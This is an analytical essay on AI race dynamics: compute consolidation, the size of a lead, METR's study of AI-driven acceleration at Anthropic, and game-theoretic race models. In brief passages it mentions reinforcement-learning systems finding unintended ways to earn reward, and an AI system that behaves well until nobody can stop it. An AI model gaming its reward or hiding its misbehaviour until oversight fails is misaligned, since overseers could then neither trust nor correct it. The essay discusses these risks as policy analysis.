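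How well compute can substitute for researchers determines whether software alone could produce an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI systems faster and faster without more chips. Whitfill and Wu find that if the two are poor substitutes, this could happen only if each improvement made the next one easier to find, even with a fixed number of human researchers. They think that condition is implausible. If the two are good substitutes, an explosion could happen under much weaker conditions.

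Concentrating compute would delay rivals least in the case where people who fear a sudden explosion in AI progress most want the delay. If researchers can't substitute for compute, taking chips from rivals slows them a lot, but a sudden explosion is also less likely. If researchers can substitute for compute, Whitfill and Wu's equations imply that a rival with half the compute takes at most twice as long to get through the explosion. Halving the rival's compute would then gain at most two months if the explosion would otherwise last two months.

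*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence on compute mixed. The limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but it is unclear whether they have to. A lab might be able to test most ideas on small models and trust that the results carry over to large ones.

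### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a leader is four months ahead of its nearest rivals. It stops when it reaches a dangerous threshold and resumes when they reach the same threshold. If nobody's compute changes, the leader can stop for four months.

Now suppose the leader takes half of its rivals' compute on the day it stops. With *a* = 0.5, the rivals need 4 ÷ 0.707 ≈ 5.7 months instead of 4, so the leader gains less than two months.

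Timing makes a large difference. If the rivals lose half their compute when the leader is still 12 months from the threshold, the work that would have taken them 16 months takes 22.6 months at 71% of their old speed. The leader, still working at its old speed, reaches the threshold after 12 months and can stop for 10.6 months before the rivals get there.

If the leader also doubles its own compute and uses it to speed up capability work, it reaches the threshold after 8.5 months and can stop for 14.1 months. The rivals arrive after 22.6 months either way, so the additional 3.5 months of stopping come entirely from building the dangerous system 3.5 months sooner. This is worth doing only if the leader actually stops and if time after the threshold is more useful than time before it, as Larsen and colleagues argued.

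The table shows how long the leader can stop, in months, for three values of *a*.

| What happens to compute | *a* = 0.25 | *a* = 0.5 | *a* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Rivals lose half when the leader reaches the threshold | 4.8 | 5.7 | 8.0 |
| Rivals lose half 12 months before that | 7.0 | 10.6 | 20.0 |
| Rivals lose half 12 months before, and the leader doubles its compute to go faster | 8.9 | 14.1 | 26.0 |

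Early consolidation gives the leader a pause of 20 months if *a* = 1, but only 7 months if *a* = 0.25. None of these figures would be enough for someone who thinks alignment needs several years of work, though most of them might satisfy someone who hopes to find and fix one serious flaw.

Halving everyone else's compute is also very hard. If the world's total is fixed, a lab that starts with 10% would need to reach 55%. A lab could more plausibly reach 25% by the end of the decade, in which case its rivals would lose only a sixth of their compute on average. With *a* = 0.5 and the same 12 months' notice, the leader could then stop for 5.5 months instead of 4.

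If that leader also used its extra compute to go faster, it would reach the threshold after 7.6 months and could then stop for 9.9 months. Of the 5.9 months it gains, 4.4 come from building the dangerous system sooner, so a lab that consolidates compute on a realistic scale gets most of its additional lead by speeding up.

### Holding rivals back for longer

The example assumes that a developer with constant compute makes steady progress. Real developers increase their compute every year, and they may have to do so just to keep up their pace, because good ideas get harder to find. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) include this effect in their model of AI's time horizon in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. The time horizon is the length of task that an AI system can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

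In their model, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon takes twice as long to double. They applied this to OpenAI's projections, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. Under those projections, AI that can complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability arrives in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the old trend suggests. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

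Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the training methods are nearly the same but the amount of compute varies. The time horizon rose with compute roughly as the model predicts, although the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. They don't regard this result as decisive. The model also assumes that only compute limits research, which rules out a software-only explosion from the start.

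The same equations imply that consolidation may slow a rival by only a limited amount. Suppose a rival loses half its compute once, and the rest then grows as fast as before. Its delay eventually levels off at the time its compute takes to double. If its compute quadrupled every year, for example, the rival would end up six months behind where it would otherwise have been.

This is close to the 6.6 months by which the rivals fall behind in the worked example, but the two approaches give different results over longer periods. If a rival is five years from the threshold, the example suggests that losing half its compute would delay it by about 25 months. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, the delay would still be about six months. A lab that wants to gain years would therefore have to keep outbidding its rivals for new chips, so that their compute grows more slowly than its own.

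### Anthropic's acceleration in 2026

The speed of the whole field may also change. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic was free to redact anything non-public and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. As a result, outsiders can't properly check the report's main conclusions.

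*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes METR as concluding that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the rate were as low as 1.3 times the earlier one or as high as 3 times. Benchmark scores gave an estimate of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

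METR attributed most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's heavy use of AI in research and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also saw no sign that training compute, compute for experiments, data or a shortage of new algorithms would seriously limit progress in the next 12 months, though it had changed its mind about this several times as more data came in.

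Compute could still matter despite these findings, because METR's confident statement is about training compute, and a lab can also speed up its research by using more compute for experiments. Tadepalli argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them proportionally more chips. When he allows for this, AI's share of the acceleration falls from the 80% METR estimated to less than half. He concludes that restricting research compute would be a promising way to regulate AI. By the same reasoning, a lab that could take research compute from its rivals might be able to slow them.

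The employees' own estimates also suggest that labour isn't the only limit on progress. In informal polls and interviews, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Under Greenblatt's equation, a twelvefold increase in labour would produce nearly fourfold progress, even with no additional compute, but METR found about twofold progress. The employees may have overestimated how much AI helped them, and some of their colleagues may have had less help. Another possible explanation is that people who write code much faster end up waiting for their experiments.

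METR's finding changes how much a lead is worth. Every lead shortens if rivals speed up as much as the leader, and lengthens if only the leader speeds up. When everyone works twice as fast, a four-month lead shrinks to two months, and taking half the rivals' compute at the threshold extends it to only 2.8 months. In the worked example, a leader that alone doubled its speed would reach the threshold after six months, while its rivals would reach it after 16, so the leader could stop for ten months without taking any chips from others.

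Anthropic's rivals are probably making progress too, since OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher and aims to have one by March 2028. But a lab that keeps its best research systems to itself could gain as large a lead as it would by halving everyone else's compute. Keeping those systems private would also be cheaper and much easier to arrange.

A self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up with a fixed supply of people and chips, would matter more than either effect. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this would require research productivity to rise by at least 15% for each point a model gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. In September 2026, two months before METR's report, they roughly estimated that the figure since the arrival of coding agents was 9% and rising. If Anthropic or a rival has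 reached 15% by 2027, a few months' lead could become a very large difference in capability, and a small error in judging the lead would be far more dangerous.

Outsiders could estimate this better if labs published more. Cunningham and colleagues ask for the shares of research spending that go to people, data, experiments and running AI researchers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking three things, including compute allocation. A company considering using its lead to slow down would need the same figures from its rivals to know how long it can safely wait.

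### How far apart developers are

In a recent essay reported by the Associated Press on WPXI, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that the American labs are usually only a few months apart and that their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to twelve months. This is why he called Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model substantial. Amodei has an interest in making a short delay sound long, but the leading American labs are probably not much further apart than he says, since they often overtake one another.

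Open-weight models also trail by months. Their developers publish the weights, the internal numbers that make a trained model work, so anyone with enough chips can run and modify the models. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open models were about three months behind the best models overall. That estimate is a year old and based on benchmark scores, which can understate the gap in practical use.

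Published models may also be misleading about the size of a lead. Mowshowitz points out that someone who saw only the public models could argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once in 2026 and otherwise continued at its old pace. The acceleration became clear only with the unreleased models METR examined. A rival may have unreleased models too, so a leader that thinks it is ten months ahead and stops for eight could find that it was only six months ahead.

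The leader can stop only until the nearest rival that keeps its compute catches up. Suppose the leader in the worked example has halved the compute of its American rivals, but Chinese developers still have all of theirs and are six to twelve months behind. The leader reaches the threshold after 12 months and the Chinese developers reach it after 18 to 24. If the gap is six months, the leader can stop for only six months instead of 10.6. Even with *a* = 1, the Chinese developers would cut the possible pause from 20 months to between 6 and 12.

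An American lab can do little to slow Chinese developers by leasing more data centres. When the United States restricted exports of the best AI chips in 2022, Chinese companies put more effort into making their own. Huawei now designs AI chips that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC produces. These are weaker than Nvidia's best and harder to make in large numbers, so export controls may well slow Chinese developers. But Anthropic wouldn't reduce Huawei's output by outbidding OpenAI for American chips. It might even intensify the race if the Chinese government took one company's dominance as proof that the two countries were racing.

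*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, and that the United States should avoid provoking it. If the paper is right about China, the six-to-twelve-month gap partly reflects how hard China has chosen to try, and China could close some of it by trying harder.

### Copying, hiring and theft

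A follower can also make progress by using ideas the leader has already developed. The easiest way to get them is to read what the leader publishes. Frontier developers now publish much less about their methods than they did before 2020, but just knowing that an approach works saves a rival many failed experiments.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had redacted METR's account of what was driving the speed-up partly because publishing it would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). The other reason was commercial secrecy, so the statement is partly self-serving. But if a written description could noticeably speed up rivals, then some of their speed depends on information that they would still have access to after compute was concentrated.

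Rivals can also imitate a model through distillation, which means collecting many of its answers and training their own model to give similar ones. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill Claude. The imitator still needs compute, but it can skip much of the expensive search for a good training method. A leader can prevent distillation by keeping its best model private, but it then gives up the sales that pay for its chips.

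Employees who move to a competitor also take knowledge with them, such as which experiments failed, even if they copy no files. In 2025, Meta set up its superintelligence lab largely by hiring researchers from its competitors, reportedly offering some of them pay worth $100 million or more.

Copying reduces the value of consolidation even when *a* is fairly high. Suppose half of a rival's speed comes from its own research, with *a* = 0.5, and the other half from copying, which needs almost no compute. If the rival loses half its compute, its speed falls to 85% of its old level, compared with 71% if it did no copying. In the worked example, this shortens the time the leader could stop from 10.6 months to 6.7. Better secrecy would recover some of the lost time, and might cost less than buying more chips.

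Theft of the weights would be much worse, because a rival that stole a model at the threshold would not have to develop one itself. The rival's lack of compute would still limit how many copies it could run and how quickly it could improve them, but the leader's pause would have lost its purpose. A long pause also gives thieves more time to steal the dangerous model. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts think espionage could make any advantage short-lived.

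There is good evidence that people will steal AI secrets. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. While working with technology companies in China, he had copied confidential files about the computers Google uses to train its AI. The files contained designs, not model weights, but Google is wealthy and has far more experience in security than any of the newer labs. Aschenbrenner devoted much of *Situational Awareness* to this problem, arguing that the American labs would lose their lead to China without much stronger security.

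### Compute overhang

A pause may also create a compute overhang, a stock of unused compute that allows a sudden jump in capability when the pause ends. If chips keep getting cheaper and more plentiful while nobody trains larger models, the first developer to resume can immediately train a much larger one. Safety researchers would have less chance to study intermediate models.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used this idea in February 2023 to argue for building AGI (AI about as capable as people at most cognitive work) sooner. He preferred a slow transition from AGI to superintelligence because it would give people more time to solve the safety problem. He thought building AGI sooner would slow the transition, since there would be less spare compute to improve the first AGI.

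A year later, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was seeking up to $7 trillion to make more AI chips. Obsolete's *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* pointed out that even 1% of this would nearly match a year's worldwide spending on chip-making equipment, and that more chips would create the overhang he had warned about. Altman didn't raise the $7 trillion, but OpenAI has since become one of the world's largest buyers of compute. His conduct is a good reason to doubt that OpenAI hurried because of concern about overhang, but it doesn't refute the argument, whose strength doesn't depend on who makes it.

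Compute consolidation can create an overhang inside the leading lab. Suppose the leader's compute quadruples every year and it pauses capability work for 10.6 months. When it resumes, it has about 3.4 times as many chips, and with *a* = 0.5 it can work about 1.8 times as fast as before the pause. This is true even if it used the chips for safety research during the pause, because it can switch them back to capability work almost immediately.

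The leader could avoid much of this jump by scaling up its training runs in small steps and testing the model after each one. It is better placed to do this than a group of competitors all resuming on the same day, as long as it still has some lead. If it has waited until its rivals catch up, it will face the same pressure to hurry as before, with several times the compute.

If the leader's leases end, a rival that had been working at 71% of its normal speed could return to full speed within months, or exceed it if the data centres had grown in the meantime. A leader whose lease from SpaceX can be ended on 90 days' notice can't safely assume that its rivals will stay slow throughout a ten-month pause.

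## Whether fewer and weaker rivals make development safer

Competition discourages caution, because a lab that spends three extra months testing a model may lose its customers, or something bigger, to a lab that doesn't. That is a reason to expect more care from a lab with a ten-month lead, although it could still take every risk it took before. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, adds that racing leaves developers less time at each level of capability to make progress on safety. Several researchers have built mathematical models of these ideas. In most of the models, a dominant leader is safer than a close race, but some also imply that a modest lead does little good, or even some harm.

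### A race in which teams choose their own safety

Much of this work builds on a model in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the AI first, so precautions slow a team down. The winning team's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

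Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity, or how much the team dislikes losing. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities. The leader can be only as careful as the runner-up allows, and the runner-up has two options:

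- It can accept defeat. The leader's AI is safe with probability *s*, so the runner-up expects *s* × (1 − *e*).
- It can cut its own safety until it wins. To overcome the gap in capability, it has to go just below *s* − gap, so that is roughly what it expects to get.

The runner-up is indifferent when *s* − gap = *s* × (1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* = gap ÷ *e*. If the leader chose more safety than this, the runner-up would gain by undercutting it. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, with safety at 1 whenever the gap exceeds *e*.

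With a gap of 0.3 and *e* = 0.6, the leader's safety is 0.5. The runner-up then expects a payoff of 0.2 whether it accepts defeat (0.5 × 0.4) or undercuts the leader on safety (0.5 − 0.3). Doubling the gap to 0.6 raises the leader's safety to 1, which reduces the chance of disaster from 50% to zero.

This supports the case for compute consolidation, since taking compute from rivals is one way to widen the gap. But the model understates the leader's incentive to take risks, because it assumes that the leader gains nothing by finishing sooner and takes risks only out of fear of the runner-up. The model also measures capability and safety on the same scale, and nobody knows how many chips or months correspond to a gap of 0.3.

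### How many rivals there are and what they know

When capabilities are public, extra teams increase the danger because they bring the runner-up closer to the leader. If each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average gap between the top two is a third with two teams and a sixth with five.

Extra teams also increase the danger when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. With more teams, each has a smaller chance of winning, so it is less likely to suffer from its own lack of precautions. The table shows the chance of disaster under the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, with *e* = 0.6 and capabilities between 0 and 1.

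| What each team knows | Two teams | Three teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 17% | 44% | 67% |
| Only its own capability | 58% | 66% | 75% |
| Everyone's capability | 48% | 59% | 72% |

However, more teams can be safer if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. With *e* = 0.5 and capabilities spread between 0 and 6, the chance of disaster is 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams cut corners in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

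Ignorance of capabilities is the safest condition in every column, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, a later paper by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, qualifies this finding. In its model, rivals who learn each other's capabilities compete less if they are far apart and harder if they are close. A lab should therefore want its rivals to know about an overwhelming lead, but it might be safer if nobody could tell that it was barely ahead.

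### When compute becomes more expensive

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, add compute to the race. Each firm buys compute and divides it between performance and safety:

- performance = *B* × (compute spent on performance)^*β*
- safety = *A* × (compute spent on safety)^*α* ÷ performance^*θ*

A firm's chance of winning is its share of total performance. Safety here means the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a safety of 4 means four-to-one odds, or an 80% chance of avoiding one. The exponents *α* and *β* describe how much extra compute helps each kind of work.

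The most important number is *θ*, which describes how the difficulty of making a system safe changes with its performance. If *θ* is 0, stronger systems are no harder to make safe. If it is high, every gain in performance makes safety much harder to achieve. It can also be negative, meaning that stronger systems are easier to make safe.

Suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5, and a firm with four-to-one odds of safety, or 80%, halves its compute but divides it in the same proportions. If *θ* is 2, its odds improve to 5.7 to one, or 85%, because the weaker system needs much less safety work. If *θ* is 0.5, they fall to 3.4 to one, or 77%. In the full model, where identical firms respond to one another, more expensive compute raises safety only if *θ* is greater than *α* ÷ *β*, which is 1 here.

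A lab that outbids its rivals for compute raises the price for everyone, so if *θ* is high, it might make the industry safer even before it gains a useful lead. But nobody has measured *θ* for frontier AI. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Anthropic researchers in which language models trained to be harmless improved with size about as well as models trained only to be helpful. That suggests *θ* is low for harmless chatbots, but it is weak evidence about systems that developers can't check.

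The model's results are more encouraging when one firm dominates. If one firm pays far less for compute than its rivals, they can hardly compete, and it can focus on safety. As the price it pays approaches zero, the chance of a safe outcome approaches 100%. Jensen and colleagues point out that this result depends on a fixed prize for winning. Real labs profit from every further gain in capability, so they have a reason to keep advancing even without a serious rival.

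Unless *θ* is low, safety falls at first as compute gets cheaper for one firm. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the same research, explains that a narrow lead can be especially bad because the firms behind may find it worth taking risks to catch up. In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, by contrast, every increase in the gap makes the leader more careful until it reaches complete safety.

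This matters because the safety-minded lab would probably have a modest advantage. With a quarter of the world's compute, it would have perhaps twice as much as its strongest rival. Jensen and colleagues work through a case with an advantage of about that size, in which one firm is twice as good as the other at turning compute into performance and a subsidy halves a firm's compute price. Subsidising the stronger firm is safest if *θ* is moderately high, and subsidising neither is safest if it is higher still.

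Favouring the more careful firm doesn't reliably help either. Suppose being careful means believing that safety is hard to achieve, and only the winner can cause a disaster. Subsidising the careful firm is then better if its rival thinks safety is far easier. If their beliefs are closer, the answer depends on the other parameters.

If being careful means fearing a disaster more, it is often better to subsidise the *less* careful firm. That firm takes fewer risks once it is ahead, and the careful firm wouldn't take many risks to catch up anyway. Subsidising the careful firm makes its reckless rival take even more risks.

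That result weakens the case for putting Anthropic, or any other lab, in front because of its values, but it doesn't settle the question. Every firm in the model still wants to win, and Jensen and colleagues say that a firm which cared only about safety would behave differently. They also found these patterns by solving the model for many sets of parameter values, and haven't proved them. But most actual labs resemble the firms in the model more than they resemble a firm that cares only about safety.

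### From three labs to one

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, studies identical labs that compete for a commercial prize and would all lose everything in a catastrophe. Each lab accepts one more month of delay only if it would reduce the total hazard by enough. The total hazard is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe could happen, added up over the dangerous period.

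More labs raise this threshold because each lab has more rivals to take the prize from and counts a smaller share of the danger as its own. The threshold is 5.0% with two labs, 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four, where 1% means that a month of delay reduces the total hazard by 0.01. In the model, the probability of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and fitted the rest of the model to it, so the pattern is more informative than the percentages.

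Gan doesn't report a threshold for a single lab, but his formula implies that it drops to 0.25%, because a lab with no rivals takes the whole hazard into account and has nobody to race. The threshold is the same under a rule that sets the best common pace for all the labs, which Gan finds would reduce the risk to about 6%. Going from three labs to two therefore lowers the risk by 22 percentage points, and going from two to one lowers it by another 47. In this model, a plan that leaves the leader with one strong competitor gets less than a third of the benefit of removing both.

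The 6% is probably too optimistic. To reach it, the labs would spend only 0.06% of their compute on capability research and take 69 months to get through a period that racing labs finish in 18. Gan's model leaves out the money labs could earn from customers along the way, which a real monopolist would consider. Each lab also keeps its own compute when others enter or leave, so the model doesn't describe what happens when chips move from one lab to another. Gan cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that is closer to this case. They found that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more developers shifts those resources towards speed.

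### Matched rivals that hold each other back

In September 2026, Amodei called for developers to slow down so that safety research could catch up. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, soon voiced support. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask whether profit-seeking firms could slow down without a government.

In one model, two firms can change speed at any time, and each sees how far the other has got. The safe level of capability rises steadily, whatever the firms do. Once either firm exceeds that level, both risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing no longer makes sense even for two evenly matched firms, and they can advance only as fast as the safe level rises. In between, either outcome is possible, so a firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

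Armstrong and colleagues would expect those evenly matched firms to take large risks. The models reach different conclusions because in *Racing to the precipice* the race ends when one team wins, and the losers can do nothing afterwards. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep competing, so a firm that slows down can speed up again if its rival cheats. If the first superintelligence gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage, *Racing to the precipice* is the more accurate model. If AI remains a market in which labs keep overtaking one another, two strong rivals that understand the danger might be nearly as careful as one dominant lab.

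In the cautious outcome that Fudenberg and Koh describe, when firms are unequal, the one that is behind always races. The leader advances to its preferred distance above the safe level, then stops until either safety or its rival catches up. Because capability is profitable, the leader may stop at a point where its existing system is already dangerous.

They also find that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress for longer, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. The easiest way for a lab to gain a lead is to keep its best research systems private, but this would weaken the mutual restraint that might have made the lead unnecessary.

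### How rivals might respond

A lab that tries to dominate its rivals may make them hate losing even more. Suppose the lab in the earlier example increases its gap from 0.3 to 0.45, perhaps at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars, but its campaign raises *e* from 0.6 to 0.9. Its safety is then 0.45 ÷ 0.9 = 0.5, the same as before.

How the lab gathers compute therefore matters, as well as how much. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging into joint projects, all of which would lower *e*. A merger can also widen the gap and remove a competitor. Secretly cornering the chip supply would probably raise *e*.

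Some commercial deals may lower it. SpaceX competes with Anthropic but also earns rent from it, so SpaceX would share in Anthropic's success. A leader could also promise its rivals a share of the profits and some say over how it uses its systems. The rivals would have to believe this promise, which gets harder as the leader grows more powerful.

Even if the leader becomes safer, the runner-up may not. With a gap of 0.3 and *e* = 0.6, the runner-up's best attempt to keep up has a safety of only 0.2. In *Racing to the precipice*, this is harmless if the runner-up loses, because only the winner can cause a disaster. Jensen and colleagues also consider a version in which any firm can cause one, so a runner-up that neglects safety to keep up endangers everyone whether or not it wins. If the leader pauses for too long, the runner-up might also win, with a far more dangerous system.

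*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gives some reason for optimism about weak rivals. In its model of competing states, a laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader, as long as the laggard isn't very capable or the two sides are only moderately hostile. The finding doesn't apply to a laggard that is both capable and very hostile. A lab that takes compute from its American rivals might make them both less capable and more hostile.

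### China and the threat of sabotage

The rival that hates losing most may be one whose compute the lab can't take. An American executive beaten by Anthropic would lose money and prestige, but a Chinese leader might fear for the survival of the state. In an example with a gap of 0.3, raising *e* from 0.6 to 0.9 lowers the leading team's safety from 0.5 to 0.33. Armstrong and colleagues didn't study values of *e* above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's victory.

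That attitude is more plausible than it sounds. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who was then running the data company Scale AI, recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". In the same passage, which Rendall and colleagues quote, the three warn that officials in an AI race might similarly accept a double-digit risk of losing control if they thought the alternative was to fall behind.

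So far, China doesn't seem to be acting this way. Rendall and colleagues point out that neither country has imposed the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and that Chinese officials don't talk in public as though they were trying to reach superintelligence first. The American government has also repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by letting Nvidia ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions. We would see much the same evidence if China had a secret programme. If it doesn't have one, a campaign to put most of the world's compute under one American company would give it a strong reason to start one.

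China could respond by spending more and testing less, or it could attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect countries to sabotage any rival project that seems headed for dominance. Those countries might begin with espionage and cyberattacks, and bomb data centres if those failed. The three call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and hope the threat alone would deter countries from trying to dominate. Fudenberg and Koh note that such threats might also help the United States and China cooperate.

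This threat is meant to deter behaviour like compute consolidation. Consolidation also gives an attacker fewer companies to infiltrate, though a large lab can spread its chips over many sites. The lab could say that it intends to stop before its systems become dangerous, but a foreign government would find it hard to tell whether the lab had paused or was racing in secret. Inspectors might help, if the lab and its own government let them in.

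Rendall and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that a military attack is likely. Superintelligence still sounds like science fiction to many policymakers, cyberattacks might not stop a large project, and both countries have nuclear weapons. They think an attack would become more likely if one side could see that the other's AI was improving itself very quickly. Unfortunately, that is also when a safety-minded leader would most want to pause.

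They also worry about Taiwan. China claims the island, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and a race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into a war. A lab that depended on a steady supply of new chips to stay ahead would have helped endanger that supply.

### Competition that rewards safety

Competition can also make companies more careful. Businesses don't want an AI system that leaks their data or deletes their files, so a lab with a reputation for reliability may win customers from its rivals. Labs also copy one another's safety practices. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy that tied its safeguards to the capability of its models, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published similar frameworks by May 2024. Supporters call this a race to the top. They fear that a dominant lab would stop improving its safety practices without pressure from rivals.

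Jensen and colleagues' model can represent this argument with a low or negative *θ*. Their example is the self-driving car, which few people would buy unless it was both good and safe. In such a market, evenly matched firms both invest heavily in safety, and making compute more expensive for everyone lowers safety. If each firm can cause a disaster, a compute discount for the stronger firm is also worse for safety than the same discount for the weaker one, because a wider gap pushes the weaker firm to cut corners. So anyone who thinks the market rewards safety in frontier AI has some reason to prefer closely matched labs to concentrating compute in one lab.

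But the market mostly rewards safety that customers can see. A car model prone to crashing soon loses buyers, whereas an AI system that behaves well until nobody can stop it would sell well in the meantime. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) accepts that labs may profit from safety if customers demand it or labs fear costly regulation, but warns that fierce competition may distort how they weigh the costs and benefits of acting responsibly.

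The size of the possible disaster weakens the incentive further. Shareholders can lose no more than their investment, so a catastrophe that killed millions of people would cost them no more than an ordinary bankruptcy. Competition therefore probably does more to prevent embarrassing failures than catastrophic ones. A dominant lab might be worse than competing labs at preventing embarrassing failures but better at preventing catastrophes.

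### More projects, more chances of a mistake

Another argument for having fewer projects applies even if they don't compete. In 2019 Bostrom compared inventing new technologies to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black one, a technology that destroys the civilisation that invents it. Each attempt to build superintelligence is also a draw. If each project independently has a 10% chance of producing a catastrophically misaligned system, the chance that at least one does is 10% with one project, 19% with two and 41% with five.

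Differences in judgement create a similar problem. If five labs each decide separately whether a system is safe enough to build, the lab that most underestimates the danger decides for everybody. Rendall and colleagues call this the "unilateralist's curse" and note that even developers who try to be responsible are likely to disagree about what is safe.

The usual answer is that the risks at different labs aren't independent, because labs hire from one another, read the same papers and train their systems in similar ways. Rendall and colleagues describe how capable systems trained by reinforcement learning, a standard method that rewards a model for good results, often find unintended ways to earn the reward. A flaw that comes from a shared method would appear at every lab, so closing four of the five labs might not reduce the risk at all.

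More projects also mean more people who might find a dangerous flaw. Suppose each lab's system has a 10% chance of having such a flaw, and each lab has a 30% chance of finding it before it does any harm. A single lab then has a 7% chance of causing a disaster. With five labs, the chance of disaster rises to 30% if the flaws are independent and each lab can find only its own. It falls to 1.7% if the five systems either all have the same flaw or all lack it, and any lab that finds it tells the others.

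Real labs fall somewhere in between. They probably share many flaws, but they don't tell one another everything, and a lab that hears a warning may ignore it. A single lab could recover some of the benefit by having several teams use different methods and letting outsiders test its models, but the teams would still have the same employer, who could overrule them all.

Consolidation has to remove projects to reduce the number of chances for a disaster, and outbidding rivals doesn't remove them. If a lab takes half of its competitors' chips, they all still build their systems, only later. The delay helps if the leader learns how to make such systems safe and tells the others in time. Otherwise, the same number of labs will each take the same risk.

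### Whether a lab can buy safety and know how much it has

These conclusions all depend on how the models assume safety is achieved. In *Racing to the precipice*, teams simply choose how safe to be. In Jensen and colleagues' model, firms become safer by devoting compute to safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the safe level of capability rises at a fixed rate, so firms can only wait. If safety mainly takes time, a dominant lab gains little by putting its extra chips into safety research, but a lead is still useful because it allows the lab to wait.

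Gan takes a middle position. In his model, half of the normal rate of safety progress needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of the compute a lab dedicates to safety. Five times the safety compute produces only about 1.6 times the progress. When Gan makes all three labs raise their safety share from 5% to 25%, they also take compute from their customers and race harder. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6%, which is still higher than most people would accept.

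The models also assume that a lab's choices produce the safety it expects, or at least that somebody knows the true odds. Suppose a dominant lab believes its odds of safety are nine to one, or 90%, but its safety work is only a tenth as effective as it thinks. In Jensen and colleagues' formula, the true odds are 0.9 to one, or 47%. Even without pressure from a rival, the lab might deploy the system because it believes the system is safe. A longer lead gives the lab more time to discover the error, but only if it keeps checking for one.

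Even the amount of effort a lab puts into safety is hard to measure. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) notes that some safety work also advances capability, and that labs don't yet keep the records an auditor would need. For example, making a model follow instructions more faithfully makes it safer in some ways, but also easier to sell. A lab could spend a ten-month lead on this kind of work, report all of it as safety research, and end up with a more capable model without knowing much more about what it would do if nobody could stop it.

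## Would the leader spend its lead?

A lab that has gathered the compute and pulled ahead still has to decide to slow down. Evidence about whether it would comes from what AI companies have promised and what they have done when caution meant giving something up.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

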